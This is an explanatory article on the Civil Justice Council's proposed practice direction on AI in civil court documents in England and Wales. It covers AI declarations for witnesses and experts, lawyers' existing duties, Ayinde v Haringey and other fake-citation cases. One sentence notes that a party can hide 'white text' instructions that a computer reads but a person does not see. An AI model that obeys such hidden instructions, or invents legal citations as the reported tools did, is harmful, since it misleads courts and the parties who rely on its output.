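# The proposed practice direction on AI in civil court documents in England and Wales

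## Court documents, the bodies involved and the origin of the proposal

On 29 October 2026 the Civil Justice Council (CJC), a public body that advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, published its final report on the use of artificial intelligence in preparing court documents. Local Government Lawyer reported in *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* that the report made 15 recommendations. The central one is a new practice direction on the use of AI in documents written for a judge to read. A practice direction is a set of detailed instructions that ranks below the rules of court. The council wants this one to bring together lawyers' existing duties. It also wants witnesses and experts to make formal declarations about AI when they give written evidence.

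The proposal covers civil cases, such as disputes over unpaid bills, broken contracts, injuries and property, but not criminal prosecutions. The council has no power to make rules, so its recommendations are not binding until other bodies act on them.

### The documents in an ordinary claim

Suppose a roofing firm claims £60,000 from a warehouse owner who refuses to pay because the new roof leaks. The firm's solicitor first prepares particulars of claim, which set out the facts the firm relies on and the sum it wants. The owner's solicitor replies with a defence. Both documents are statements of case, also called pleadings. A legal representative (a solicitor, barrister or other authorised lawyer acting for a party) usually writes and signs them. Each must also carry a statement of truth, a signed confirmation of belief in the facts stated. The client may sign this statement instead of the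 representative.

The next stage is disclosure, when each side reveals the relevant documents it holds, in this case emails, invoices and photographs of the roof. Solicitors normally organise the search, and the party signs the statement that goes with the list of documents. Judges have accepted software in this work since 2016, when Master Matthews approved technology-assisted review in Pyrrho Investments v MWB. In this kind of review, a program learns from lawyers' decisions on sample documents and then sorts the rest.

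*Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, the Civil Justice Council's interim report of February 2026, uses "court documents" to mean documents created in order to be provided to the court. The emails and invoices themselves are therefore not court documents. If the warehouse owner had a chatbot write an angry email to the roofers two years ago, that email falls outside the definition, even if it later appears in the disclosure list.

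Each side now needs evidence. The roofers' foreman remembers what the owner asked for and what the weather was like that week, and a witness statement records those memories. The foreman is a witness of fact, a person who gives evidence of what they saw, heard or did. Under the rules, the statement should be in the witness's own words where practicable. In practice, a solicitor usually interviews the witness and drafts the statement, and the witness then checks it and signs a statement of truth. The Business and Property Courts hear most large commercial disputes in England and Wales, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In those courts, a lawyer who helped to prepare a trial statement must sign a certificate as well. Witness statements are also used for purposes other than trial. For example, if the owner's solicitor needs more time to file the defence, the solicitor may personally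 make a statement explaining why.

The foreman can describe the leak, but an opinion on whether the roofing membrane was defective has to come from an expert, perhaps a surveyor, who inspects the roof and writes an expert report. The expert signs a special form of the statement of truth in the report, and owes the court a duty that overrides any duty to the side paying the fee.

Shortly before the hearing, the barristers file skeleton arguments, which are written outlines of the points they will make. A skeleton argument carries the lawyer's name and needs no statement of truth. Barristers often file chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries with it, and the two sides may agree some of these.

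The CJC's working group sorted court documents into four categories: statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents, witness statements, and expert reports. It dealt with disclosure lists separately. Much of its reasoning depends on whose words a document is supposed to contain. A witness statement should be the witness's own account even if a solicitor typed it, so an AI tool that improves the phrasing could do damage there that it would not do in a skeleton argument, which is understood to be a lawyer's work.

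### The rules and the bodies behind them

The Civil Procedure Rules (CPR) govern civil cases like the roofers' in the County Court, the High Court and the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal. Practice directions supplement the CPR with detailed instructions for parties, sometimes including the exact wording of a declaration. They take their numbers from the parts of the CPR they supplement. For example, Part 32 covers evidence, and Practice Direction 32 (PD 32) covers how to set out a witness statement. PD 57AC requires the extra certificate in the Business and Property Courts.

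The CJC keeps the civil justice system under review and recommends changes. *AI in the Courtroom*, a law firm's commentary (Spencer West, 2026), describes it as an advisory body established under the Civil Procedure Act 1997. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) is the statutory committee that makes the CPR and works on the text of practice directions, so the CJC addressed its call for a new practice direction to the CPRC.

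Lawyers also answer to professional regulators, solicitors to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and barristers to the Bar Standards Board. The Legal Services Board oversees both regulators. The working group considered from the start that guidance for lawyers was a matter for the professional bodies. It had to decide whether guidance was enough or the courts also needed procedural rules, and it counted practice directions as rules for this purpose.

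### From working group to interim report

The Civil Justice Council (CJC) agreed to set up a working group on the use of AI by legal representatives at its annual strategy meeting in January 2025, according to its web page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. This was some months before the High Court's judgment in Ayinde, the leading English case on fake citations, so the group did not start as a response to that case. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the group, later hinted at it during a panel at London International Disputes Week, and a CJC spokesperson confirmed it to the Law Society Gazette. TheNigeriaLawyer retold the Gazette's story in *Fake citations UK Civil Justice Council establishes AI working group*, when fake citations were already in the news.

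The web page names eight members. Birss and the deputy chair, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, are judges. Four others came from the council: Dan Hoadley (digital technology), Professor Sue Prince (lay representative), John Cuss (a solicitor) and Dr John Sorabji (a barrister). Shobana Iyer represented the Bar Council and Lisa McClory the Law Society, the professional bodies for barristers and solicitors. The interim report's list omits Hoadley but is otherwise the same. No member represented a body for expert witnesses, although experts are among those who would have to make a declaration.

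The group's terms of reference required it to produce a consultation paper and then a final report on whether the courts needed rules for lawyers' use of AI in court documents. The original terms covered expert reports, but only as documents that lawyers help to prepare. They did not cover an expert who drafted a report with a chatbot and without a lawyer's involvement. The group asked for a wider remit, and the terms now include experts' own use of AI.

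The group did not examine AI use by judges, or by litigants in person, who conduct their cases without a lawyer. It also excluded the deliberate use of AI to put false evidence before a court. It excluded what it called administrative uses, such as spell-checking, transcription and formatting, because these do not create substantive content.

The Civil Justice Council published its interim report on 17 February 2026. The best-known problem it describes is hallucination, in which an AI system produces false material that looks real, such as a citation of a case that does not exist. It also lists less familiar problems. A language model can carry the biases of its training data into a pleading, where they may be harder to spot than an invented case. AI makes it easier to forge documents, images and video. A party can also hide instructions in a document as "white text", which a computer reads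 but a human reader does not see.

The group provisionally proposed that most documents should need no statement about AI. Statements of case and skeleton arguments would not need one as long as they named the legal representative taking professional responsibility for them. The group saw no pressing case for requiring one in disclosure lists either. For witness statements prepared for trial, it proposed that the lawyer should declare that AI had not generated the content. Experts would have to explain any use of AI that was not administrative and name the tools. These were proposals for discussion, most of them presented with alternatives, and the October recommendations differ from them in some respects.

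### What the consultation found

Consultees had eight weeks to respond, until midnight on 14 April 2026. Under the cover sheet for responses, the Civil Justice Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents Consultation* (2026), they could choose which questions to answer and whether to respond publicly, anonymously or in confidence.

The working group published an update on the results around the end of June, though Local Government Lawyer places it in July. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) quotes the group as reporting "a high degree of alignment across respondents" on documents that lawyers write. Respondents generally thought existing professional duties were sufficient for pleadings, skeleton arguments and similar documents. The group agreed, subject to finalising its position, and saw no present need for further formal requirements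 about AI in those documents.

It is hard to know how much weight to give that agreement. Birss thanked people for "the many responses" in a foreword to the final report, but neither the foreword as quoted in the press nor the coverage of the update gives a number or a breakdown by type of respondent. The respondents were also self-selected. One was the law firm Weightmans, whose *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) welcomed the outcome on behalf of insurers and the firms that act for them, many of which already draft with AI. If most of the responses came from firms in that position, their view that lawyers' existing duties are adequate is unsurprising, though it may still be right.

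On witness statements, respondents repeatedly stressed the need to preserve the witness's own recollection, and some feared that AI tools could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that nobody would readily notice. They differed on whether this called for new safeguards. The working group also seemed undecided. It observed that many of the concerns overlapped with existing principles on preparing and testing evidence and were not new problems created by AI. The courts already use statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination to deal with embellished evidence, and the group wanted to consider whether those were enough. Local Government Lawyer reported in *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* that the group was also asking whether a declaration would help the administration of justice or merely complicate it.

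The group was further along on expert evidence. It supported "proportionate transparency" about experts' use of AI but had not yet specified what an expert would have to reveal. It also acknowledged that litigants in person raised distinct problems. More research on witness statements would follow, then a draft for the council, with the final report due later in the year.

The Court of Appeal referred to the CJC's consultation in a criminal case reported by Legal Futures. A judge at Lewes Crown Court had halted a rape trial because the complainant had used AI to rehearse for cross-examination. The Court of Appeal ordered the trial to go ahead and suggested that prosecutors, police chiefs and the committee responsible for criminal procedure rules might consider how to regulate AI in criminal cases. Any resulting rules would be separate from the civil practice direction.

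### The final report and its chairman

The final report is dated 29 October 2026, though some accounts place it in November. Local Government Lawyer covered it the next day, as did Legal Futures in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Carolino (2026) wrote about it on 3 November in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*.

Respondents had disagreed on whether to require declarations about AI. The working group favoured requiring them from witnesses of fact and experts, but not from lawyers for their pleadings and skeleton arguments. Respondents had also asked for guidance on litigants in person. This was outside the terms of reference, but the group recommended that the CJC take it up with the CPRC "as a matter of urgency".

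Reports on the project give Birss different titles because he changed posts during it. He was Deputy Head of Civil Justice when the council set up the group. He became Chancellor of the High Court in November 2025, as JUVE Patent noted in *Colin Birss takes on further administrative duties*, and the interim report uses that title. On 1 October 2026 a reorganisation of the High Court created a Business and Property Division, and he became its president, the post he held on the day of the final report.

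Two days later, on 31 October 2026, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and chair of the CJC, was due to retire (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary*, 2026), and Birss was to succeed him. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, wrote that Birss would take over in November, and Scottish Legal News was already using his new title ahead of a lecture on 20 November (*New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*). The Master of the Rolls is Head of Civil Justice and chairs both the CJC and the CPRC (Solicitor News, *Lord Justice Birss appointed as next Master of the Rolls*). Birss, who led the work on the recommendations, therefore now chairs the committee that has to decide what to do with them.

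## The test the practice direction would apply to AI use

The Civil Justice Council wants the practice direction to take a "functional, risk-based approach" to AI. Local Government Lawyer explained that the rules would focus on whether AI has generated or influenced the substantive content of a document, and on the risk this creates for the proceedings. Substantive content is what a document says, as opposed to its spelling or layout. The rules would not focus on the choice of tool. On witness statements, the working group stressed that it was focusing on "the result of such use, not on the use itself", Legal Futures reported.

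Suppose that in the roofers' claim a chatbot wrote one paragraph of the foreman's witness statement and one paragraph of the barrister's skeleton argument. The risks differ because the foreman's paragraph should record what the foreman remembers, and a judge cannot easily tell if it does not. The barrister's paragraph is an argument, which the judge can check against the cases and for which the barrister is responsible. Under the council's scheme, the foreman could not truthfully sign the AI declaration, while the barrister would not have to mention the chatbot. A surveyor who used a chatbot to write a paragraph of an expert report could keep the paragraph but would have to explain how AI contributed to it.

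### What the practice direction would contain

The working group regarded lawyers and their professional regulators as the starting point for regulating AI in court documents, with the practice direction as a supplement. This helps explain why much of the proposed text would restate existing law. In the passage that Legal Futures quoted, the group wrote that the practice direction should "consolidate and clarify" the court's existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility when lawyers use AI. It should also give guidance on the existing sanctions for misuse, which range from public criticism to contempt proceedings.

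Neither part would create a new duty. A lawyer who relies on an invented case already breaches professional obligations. But solicitors now have to piece together their duties from professional codes, the Ayinde judgment and guidance that the judiciary wrote for judges.

The practice direction would also give guidance on particular uses of AI, such as preparing witness statements. Guidance on disclosure may follow, depending on a separate working group reviewing PD 57AD, the practice direction on disclosure in the Business and Property Courts. This may not be urgent, since the Civil Justice Council's interim report relied on anecdotal evidence that parties were cooperating over AI in disclosure, and the group knew of no dispute that had needed a judge. But it expected AI to raise new issues, such as whether a party must reveal its prompts and the sample documents on which it tested them.

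Other recommendations need changes outside the new practice direction. The table groups those that press accounts describe, and its rows do not follow the report's own list of 15 recommendations.

| Recommendation | Who would act, and where | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Take a functional, risk-based approach to AI | CPRC, in the new practice direction | Carolino; Legal Futures |
| Restate the position on accuracy, verification and responsibility when lawyers use AI | CPRC, in the new practice direction | Carolino; Legal Futures |
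| Give guidance on existing sanctions | CPRC, in the new practice direction | Carolino; Legal Futures |
| Give guidance on preparing witness statements | CPRC, in the new practice direction | Carolino; Legal Futures |
| Give guidance on disclosure | CPRC, in the new practice direction, subject to the review of PD 57AD | Legal Futures |
| Require an AI declaration from witnesses of fact | Court rules; the accounts do not name the instrument | Legal Futures; Local Government Lawyer |
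| Require an AI declaration from experts | An amendment to the CPR | Carolino |
| Revise the guidance for experts on using AI | The existing guidance for experts | Carolino |
| Explore joint guidance for lawyers, and include responsible AI use in training | Professional regulators, including the Legal Services Board | Legal Futures |
| Consider AI use by litigants in person, urgently | CJC with the CPRC, which would then revise the practice direction if necessary | Carolino; Legal Futures |
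| Do not require lawyers in general to declare AI use or name their tools | No change | Local Government Lawyer |
| Do not make parties ask the court's permission to use AI | No change | Carolino |

The binding words of the declarations may therefore be outside the new practice direction. In February the group proposed putting the declaration for most trial witness statements in Part 32 of the CPR, and the declaration for experts in PD 35, which sets the wording of an expert's statement of truth. If the CPRC keeps to that plan, the new practice direction would explain the test, but people would make the declarations under those other provisions.

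### From administrative uses to "generated or influenced"

The test developed from the interim report's distinction between administrative uses of AI, such as correcting grammar or transcribing speech, and uses that create substantive content. The group was mainly concerned with generative AI, which produces text, images or video in response to prompts. The group warned that the distinctions would not be the same in every context.

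In February, the group proposed a declaration for trial witness statements in which a lawyer would state that AI "has not been used for the purposes of generating" the content. Generating included altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence. The October version adds the word "influenced", which seems to replace those five verbs, and omits the reference to purpose.

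Dropping the reference to purpose could change the outcome. For example, an AI spell-checker might change "the sealant was not dry" to "the sealant was now dry" in the foreman's draft without anyone noticing. The February declaration would arguably still have been true, because nobody used the tool to generate content. The October declaration would be false, because AI has changed the statement's content. That fits the group's emphasis on results, but it means an honest witness could sign a false declaration by accident.

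The White Book, the standard practitioners' commentary on the CPR, already contained something close to the new wording. According to the interim report, the White Book's editors thought the existing rules seemed to prevent the use of generative AI in witness statements, at least where it "suggests any substantive content". A suggestion that a person adopts has influenced them, so the word "influenced" is a smaller change than it looks.

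The group also asked consultees whether the term "artificial intelligence" was clear enough to use in a rule. It accepted that the technical meaning was open to significant debate, but thought the term might be clear enough in this context. A test based on results makes the definition less important, because nobody needs to decide whether a spell-checker is AI if it only corrected spelling. The definition still matters for some software, such as the document-assembly programs many law firms use to build documents out of standard paragraphs from a user's answers to a questionnaire. These programs generate substantive content, so whether the test covers them depends on whether they count as AI. The press accounts of the final report mention no definition.

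### Uses near the line

Correcting grammar is an administrative use and rephrasing evidence is not, but the same tool often does both. Suppose a foreman's draft witness statement says "I told him the flashing weren't done", and a grammar tool offers "I informed him that the flashing was incomplete". This corrects the grammar, but "weren't done" could mean that nobody had started the flashing (the metal strips that seal a roof's joints), while "incomplete" suggests that somebody had. The difference could matter in a dispute about who left the roof open to the rain.

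The interim report discussed a solicitor who uses AI to express what a witness has said in a better way. The group observed that solicitors might make such improvements themselves, but thought this would appear to go beyond what PD 57AC permits. The safest course for the foreman is to let the tool change "weren't" to "wasn't" and to refuse the new sentence. The distinction does not matter in practice for a skeleton argument, because the barrister makes no declaration and may rewrite freely.

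Meeting summaries are a harder case than transcription. Transcription is administrative, but many meeting tools also generate a summary, for which the software selects which parts of the conversation to keep. Suppose a solicitor interviews the foreman by video and then writes the statement from the AI summary without using AI again. If the summary left out the foreman's remark that it had rained that morning, the statement will probably leave it out too, even though the software wrote none of the statement. A test limited to generated content would arguably miss this, whereas "influenced" covers it.

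PD 57AC already requires a solicitor who drafts a trial statement to stay within the record or notes of the interview. An AI summary could be treated as such a record. In February, the working group worried that AI could make statements misleading unless lawyers had to keep their notes or audio of the interview. Without the recording, nobody could check the summary against what the witness said.

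Even transcription may be riskier than the label "administrative" suggests. The interim report noted that no general rule requires lawyers to check the output of automatic transcription tools. In family justice, which is outside the council's proposal, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported that social workers' use of these tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents". If a transcript changes a witness's meaning, it affects the content of any statement based on it, even though the lawyer used the tool for an administrative task.

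The working group disagreed about whether to concern itself with AI research software whose results end up in skeleton arguments. A tool that proposes an argument influences the document, and if the barrister pastes the argument in, the tool has generated part of the document. The disagreement matters less now that the council has decided against AI declarations in skeleton arguments, and the barrister has the same duty to check an argument whatever its source.

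Research tools could still cause difficulty in expert reports. In February the group found it hard to see why experts should necessarily have to disclose using AI for research, or to extract material from a large volume of documents. Yet if AI finds the study on which a surveyor bases an opinion about the roofing membrane, it has surely influenced the content of the report. The October test, read literally, would require a declaration in that case, although it could be short.

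### How far "influenced" reaches

The extra word makes no difference in blatant cases. R v Gibson, a criminal appeal that the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, concerned a victim's statement about the effects of the crime. A police officer had uploaded the victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, wrote that the statement drew on the victim's interview. But Copilot had written the text. A civil witness statement made this way would fail the test on the word "generated" alone.

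"Influenced" matters when a person has written every word. It closes a loophole in which a witness asks a chatbot for a draft and then retypes it with a few changes. It is harder to decide how much further the word should reach. Before the interview, the foreman might ask a chatbot to arrange two years of emails in date order, read the result and remember a forgotten meeting with the warehouse owner. Or the solicitor might ask AI to suggest questions for the interview. In either case, the foreman's answers may be truthful and entirely in the foreman's own words, but the statement would have been different without AI.

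Lawyers have raised this problem since the report came out. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reported their concern that even routine preparation and research could fall within the proposal. The wording as reported also sets no threshold, so a chatbot that supplied one date would count as influencing the content, as would one that shaped the whole account.

The working group wanted the witness's declaration to secure the integrity of the evidence and ensure that witnesses give it in their own words. That purpose suggests that AI that changes the wording or adds facts should count. A list of emails in date order probably should not, any more than rereading the emails would. But a judge could reasonably decide that a chatbot's timeline counts if it left out half the correspondence, since it might distort a witness's memory more than a change of phrasing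 would.

The CPRC could reduce the uncertainty by adding a word like "materially", or by giving examples of what counts and what doesn't. Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* reported an expert's view of the February proposals that "precision is needed". The final report seems less precise than those proposals on this point, because it replaces a list of five fairly specific verbs with one general verb.

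A witness also has to know how AI was used before making a declaration about it. The interim report warned that it might soon be difficult to tell when and how someone had used AI, because it was becoming part of ordinary legal tools. The group gave this as a reason against declarations in statements of case, but it also applies to witness statements. The foreman signs a document that a solicitor drafted, and cannot know whether the solicitor worked from an AI summary without asking.

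### General requirements the council rejected

The council decided against requiring an AI declaration on every court document. According to Local Government Lawyer, the council concluded that lawyers should remain responsible, under their existing obligations, for the accuracy and reliability of statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents. Carolino reported that the council opposed declarations beyond those for witnesses of fact and experts.

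The interim report had given more practical reasons. Any such rule would have to specify which uses of AI a lawyer must declare, and these range from generating assertions of fact to checking spelling. A declaration that did more than accept professional responsibility might also raise more questions for the court and add to delays. Consultees largely agreed that no new rule was necessary.

Some American courts require lawyers to declare their use of AI and certify that they have checked every citation. There is a reasonable argument for this, since signing such a certificate might prompt a busy lawyer to do the checking. But lawyers in England and Wales already have to check their citations, and one who files them unread may well sign the certificate without reading it. A declaration also becomes less useful as AI use spreads, because a judge learns little from a statement that appears on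 nearly every document.

The council also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name the AI tools they have used. In February the working group had noted that naming the tool would be more transparent and would help to confirm that the lawyer had used a recognised and trusted model. But the group also thought it might suggest that responsibility for the content had shifted from the lawyer to the tool, which it considered undesirable. The test's focus on results also weighs against the requirement, since knowing which tool produced a citation does not establish whether the citation is correct.

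This rejection concerns lawyers. The interim report proposed that experts name their tools, and that parties who used publicly available machine translation for a witness statement identify the program so that opponents could check the translation. The final report recommends that experts give enough detail for the court and the other side to test their evidence, which will sometimes be hard to do without naming the tool.

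The final report also did not recommend requiring parties to apply for the court's permission to use AI in preparing their material. In February the working group had thought that a milder rule, providing for applications by parties who wished to use AI, "may assist", though it acknowledged that they could already apply. Carolino reported the October decision without the group's reasons. One likely reason is that permission is most useful where the rules otherwise forbid something, as they do for some uses of AI in New South Wales. The council's proposals would not prohibit any particular tool, and a requirement to apply would have sent routine drafting choices to judges for approval.

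## Documents that lawyers write and sign

Under the Civil Justice Council's proposal, a barrister who has a chatbot draft an entire skeleton argument would not have to tell the judge. The document would need no AI declaration because it carries the barrister's name, and the barrister is responsible for everything in it, whatever software produced it. The same rule would apply to statements of case, chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries.

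In February the working group proposed no further rules for these documents, on the express condition that each one name the lawyer responsible for it. The Civil Justice Council's interim report gave little weight to the fact that statements of case also carry a statement of truth while skeleton arguments do not. The group cared more about whether the court could tell who was taking professional responsibility. According to Legal Futures, the final report kept that position.

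Judges already work on much the same basis. Under the judiciary's guidance of October 2025, lawyers who use AI responsibly have no reason to mention it, though this depends on the context. Under the same guidance, judges may sometimes need to ask lawyers to confirm that they have checked research done with a chatbot. A judge who is suspicious of a document can therefore ask about it without a rule requiring every lawyer to make a declaration in advance.

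Garfield Law, an extreme example, uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) required the firm to designate solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards. A declaration of AI use on Garfield's documents would add little, since the firm's use of AI is publicly known. If something is wrong with a document, the court needs to know which solicitor is responsible for it.

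Most firms use AI less visibly. Lawyers increasingly use it, often within software they already have, to summarise background material for a pleading, put events in date order or produce appendices. A solicitor might not be able to tell whether AI contributed to a particular paragraph, but can still check that the paragraph is right.

### The professional duties

A lawyer's name on a document matters to the court only because the lawyer must follow certain rules. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, set out those rules in her judgment in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025).

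Under the Bar Standards Board's Code of Conduct, barristers owe a duty to the court in the administration of justice, and must act with honesty and integrity and do competent work. They must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, and must not draft a document containing any contention they do not consider properly arguable.

The SRA's code for solicitors is similar. Solicitors must not mislead the court, including by omission, or waste its time, and they may only put forward statements and submissions that are properly arguable. They must tell the court about cases and legislation they know of that are likely to affect the outcome. They must also provide a competent service, and they remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

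The court explained how the rules that Sharp listed apply to AI, although none of them mentions it. Lawyers who research the law with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. These sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. A lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research has the same duty, just as they would if a trainee had done the work.

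### Ayinde v Haringey

The Ayinde judgment of 6 June 2025 dealt with two unrelated cases. Judges had referred both to a Divisional Court, a High Court bench of more than one judge, under the Hamid jurisdiction. This is the court's power to regulate its own procedures and enforce the duties that lawyers owe it.

Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision on his housing need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was still a pupil (a trainee barrister). She drafted and signed grounds of claim that cited five cases that do not exist. One was El Gendi v Camden, whose citation number belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. Forey also wrote in the grounds that the Housing Act requires councils to provide accommodation during a review, though under the Act they only "may" do so.

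The council's solicitor wrote in February 2025 that nobody could find the cases. Haringey Law Centre, which had instructed Forey, asked the barrister for copies several times but never received them. In March it sent the council a reply, drafted by Forey, that described the mistakes as "cosmetic errors" and offered to correct them later, but nobody corrected them. In April Mr Justice Ritchie made a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay for costs their own conduct has caused. Forey and the law centre each had to pay £2,000, and the judge required a referral to their regulators. Forey said the citation had come from a personal list of cases. Ritchie rejected that explanation but could not determine whether Forey had used AI.

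In the Divisional Court, Forey still denied using AI tools, but conceded that AI-generated summaries in internet search results might have played a part. In the court's view, Forey had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and then untruthfully denied it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, so the case met the threshold for contempt proceedings.

The court nevertheless decided not to start contempt proceedings. Some of the facts would have been hard to settle in summary proceedings, and questions remained about the people who had trained and supervised Forey. She was also a very junior barrister, and had already faced public criticism and a referral to the regulator. The court warned that its leniency was "not a precedent". It referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board and the law centre's solicitor to the SRA, and cleared the paralegal who had passed messages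 between them.

The second case was an £89.4 million claim by Hamad Al-Haroun against Qatar National Bank and another company. Al-Haroun and his solicitor had put 45 citations before the court. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, and many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or were irrelevant to the application. Al-Haroun had done the research, partly with public AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. One of the fake decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application. A deliberate attempt to deceive her with it could never have worked, and the court accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false. It found no basis for contempt proceedings but referred him to the SRA.

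### The sanctions for false material

The practice direction's guidance on sanctions would presumably restate the powers that Sharp set out. The table summarises these powers, with examples from the same judgment.

| Sanction | When a court may use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism in a judgment | For any breach of duty, but rarely enough on its own for fake material | Both Ayinde cases, along with referrals |
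| Costs order or wasted costs order | For a wasted costs order, when improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has caused unnecessary costs | £2,000 each from Forey and the law centre |
| Striking out a case | When the court needs to protect its process from abuse | Bandla v SRA (2025), an appeal by a former solicitor who cited 25 non-existent cases |
| Referral to a regulator | When a lawyer has probably broken professional rules, as false citations usually show | Forey and the solicitors in both cases |
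| Contempt proceedings, with up to two years in prison | When a person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true | Threshold met for Forey, but no proceedings |
| Referral to the police | When there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as perverting the course of justice | None involving AI; a barrister once went to prison for 12 months over a fake authority |

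The choice depends on facts such as how the false material reached the court, how much time and money other people spent because of it, and whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation.

Negligence is not enough for contempt of court, and lawyers who fail to check a chatbot's citations are usually careless rather than dishonest. The court therefore usually refers them to their regulator, perhaps with a wasted costs order. The regulator decides what to investigate.

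### A County Court case from 2026

*Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), a small dispute about the return of goods, shows how judges now use these powers. The claimant's solicitors filed three appeal documents with wrong or irrelevant case citations. The documents also contained remarks such as "your client was a litigant in person", which read like advice to a lawyer. The opposing barrister noticed the problems, and the judge ordered the solicitors to explain themselves. Judge Grimshaw gave the resulting judgment in April.

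The solicitor running the case had qualified in 1995 and had no disciplinary record. A paralegal had used research tools, including those in the firm's practice management software, to find and summarise cases. The summaries were meant as internal notes but ended up in the bundle of papers for the appeal. The solicitor had read them without checking the citations and accepted that the paralegal might have used AI.

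Grimshaw found recklessness about accuracy but not enough evidence that anyone had knowingly misled the court. Contempt proceedings would have been disproportionate. Both the solicitor and the firm's director had apologised, and the cited cases seemed to exist, although some had the wrong citation and none supported the point made. Even so, public criticism was not enough, so the judge referred both solicitors to the SRA and ordered that the judgment be published.

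The facts support the working group's view that AI is hard to separate from ordinary legal software, but they raise a problem for its reliance on a name. The director's name was at the end of the skeleton argument, yet both solicitors told the court that the director had neither written nor supervised it. They blamed the firm's template, an explanation the judge struggled to accept. The name gave the court someone to question, but it did not show whether anyone had checked the document, and nobody had.

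Large firms have had similar trouble. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reported in May that Pinsent Masons, an international firm, and three of its solicitors had been referred to the SRA after "hallucinations" in court, and that the firm had referred itself.

### False citations since Ayinde

One objection to the council's approach is that lawyers already had these duties and have continued to cite nonexistent cases. The best current count for England and Wales comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which searched published judgments. It found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of them, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

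That figure includes AI-generated witness statements and at least one criminal case, so it is not a count of false citations by civil lawyers. But a search of published judgments also misses cases without one. The public can read about the Rodney case because the judge ordered a transcript.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of false-citation cases, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The total rose from 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by 28 October, the day before the council's final report (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). That is a fast increase for eight weeks, though some of it may reflect closer checking by judges and opponents. Neither headline total separates lawyers from people representing themselves.

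The Crown Prosecution Service, the public body that conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, has also cited a fictitious authority to the High Court more than once. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the court called the latest instance "unsatisfactory" but decided that it did not affect the outcome.

These numbers show that a widely publicised warning from senior judges has not stopped false citations. They do not establish that the duties are failing, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers now prepare with AI or how many false citations there would be without the threat of a referral.

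Press accounts of the final report contain no direct reply from the group to this objection, so its answer has to be inferred from its reasoning and recommendations. Since the duties and sanctions already exist, the group wants to make them clearer and improve lawyers' training.

An AI declaration would probably not have prevented the best-documented cases. Forey denied using AI and might well have denied it on a form too. Al-Haroun's solicitor had taken the research from a client, and could have signed a truthful statement about their own AI use. The solicitor in Rodney seems not to have been sure whether the paralegal had used AI.

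A certificate that somebody had looked up every citation would fit these facts better. It would apply to every citation regardless of source, so nobody would have to decide which uses of AI to declare. But Rodney supports the worry that careless lawyers would sign it unread. The solicitor had signed a statement of truth on one of the faulty documents. Such a statement covers facts and not law, but the solicitor had evidently signed it without reading the document carefully.

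### Guidance and training from the regulators

The council's approach leaves much to the regulators, which had published warnings well before Ayinde. The Bar Standards Board wrote about fictional citations in October 2023, and the SRA explained hallucination in a report the following month. The Bar Council told barristers in January 2024 not to take the output of language models on trust.

Sharp concluded that publishing such guidance "on its own is insufficient". The court sent its judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court, and asked them to consider urgently what more to do. It also wanted heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that judges in future Hamid hearings would ask whether they had.

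The final report recommends that the regulators, including the Legal Services Board, "explore the possibility" of joint guidance and ensure that professional training covers responsible AI use. This includes any compulsory ethics training they introduce as part of lawyers' continuing education. Local Government Lawyer reported that the council wanted the regulators to promote a consistent approach.

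Ayinde shows why joint guidance could help. The law centre did not normally check its barristers' citations, because it relied on their expertise. Forey said that nobody in chambers had checked her written work, though her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision. A barrister and a solicitor working on the same document answer to different regulators, and joint guidance could settle which of them has to look up the cases. More guidance like the existing guidance would be less useful, given what the Divisional Court said about it. Training is more likely to reach lawyers who do not read guidance. In Rodney both solicitors took an online course on generative AI, but only after the judge had called them to account.

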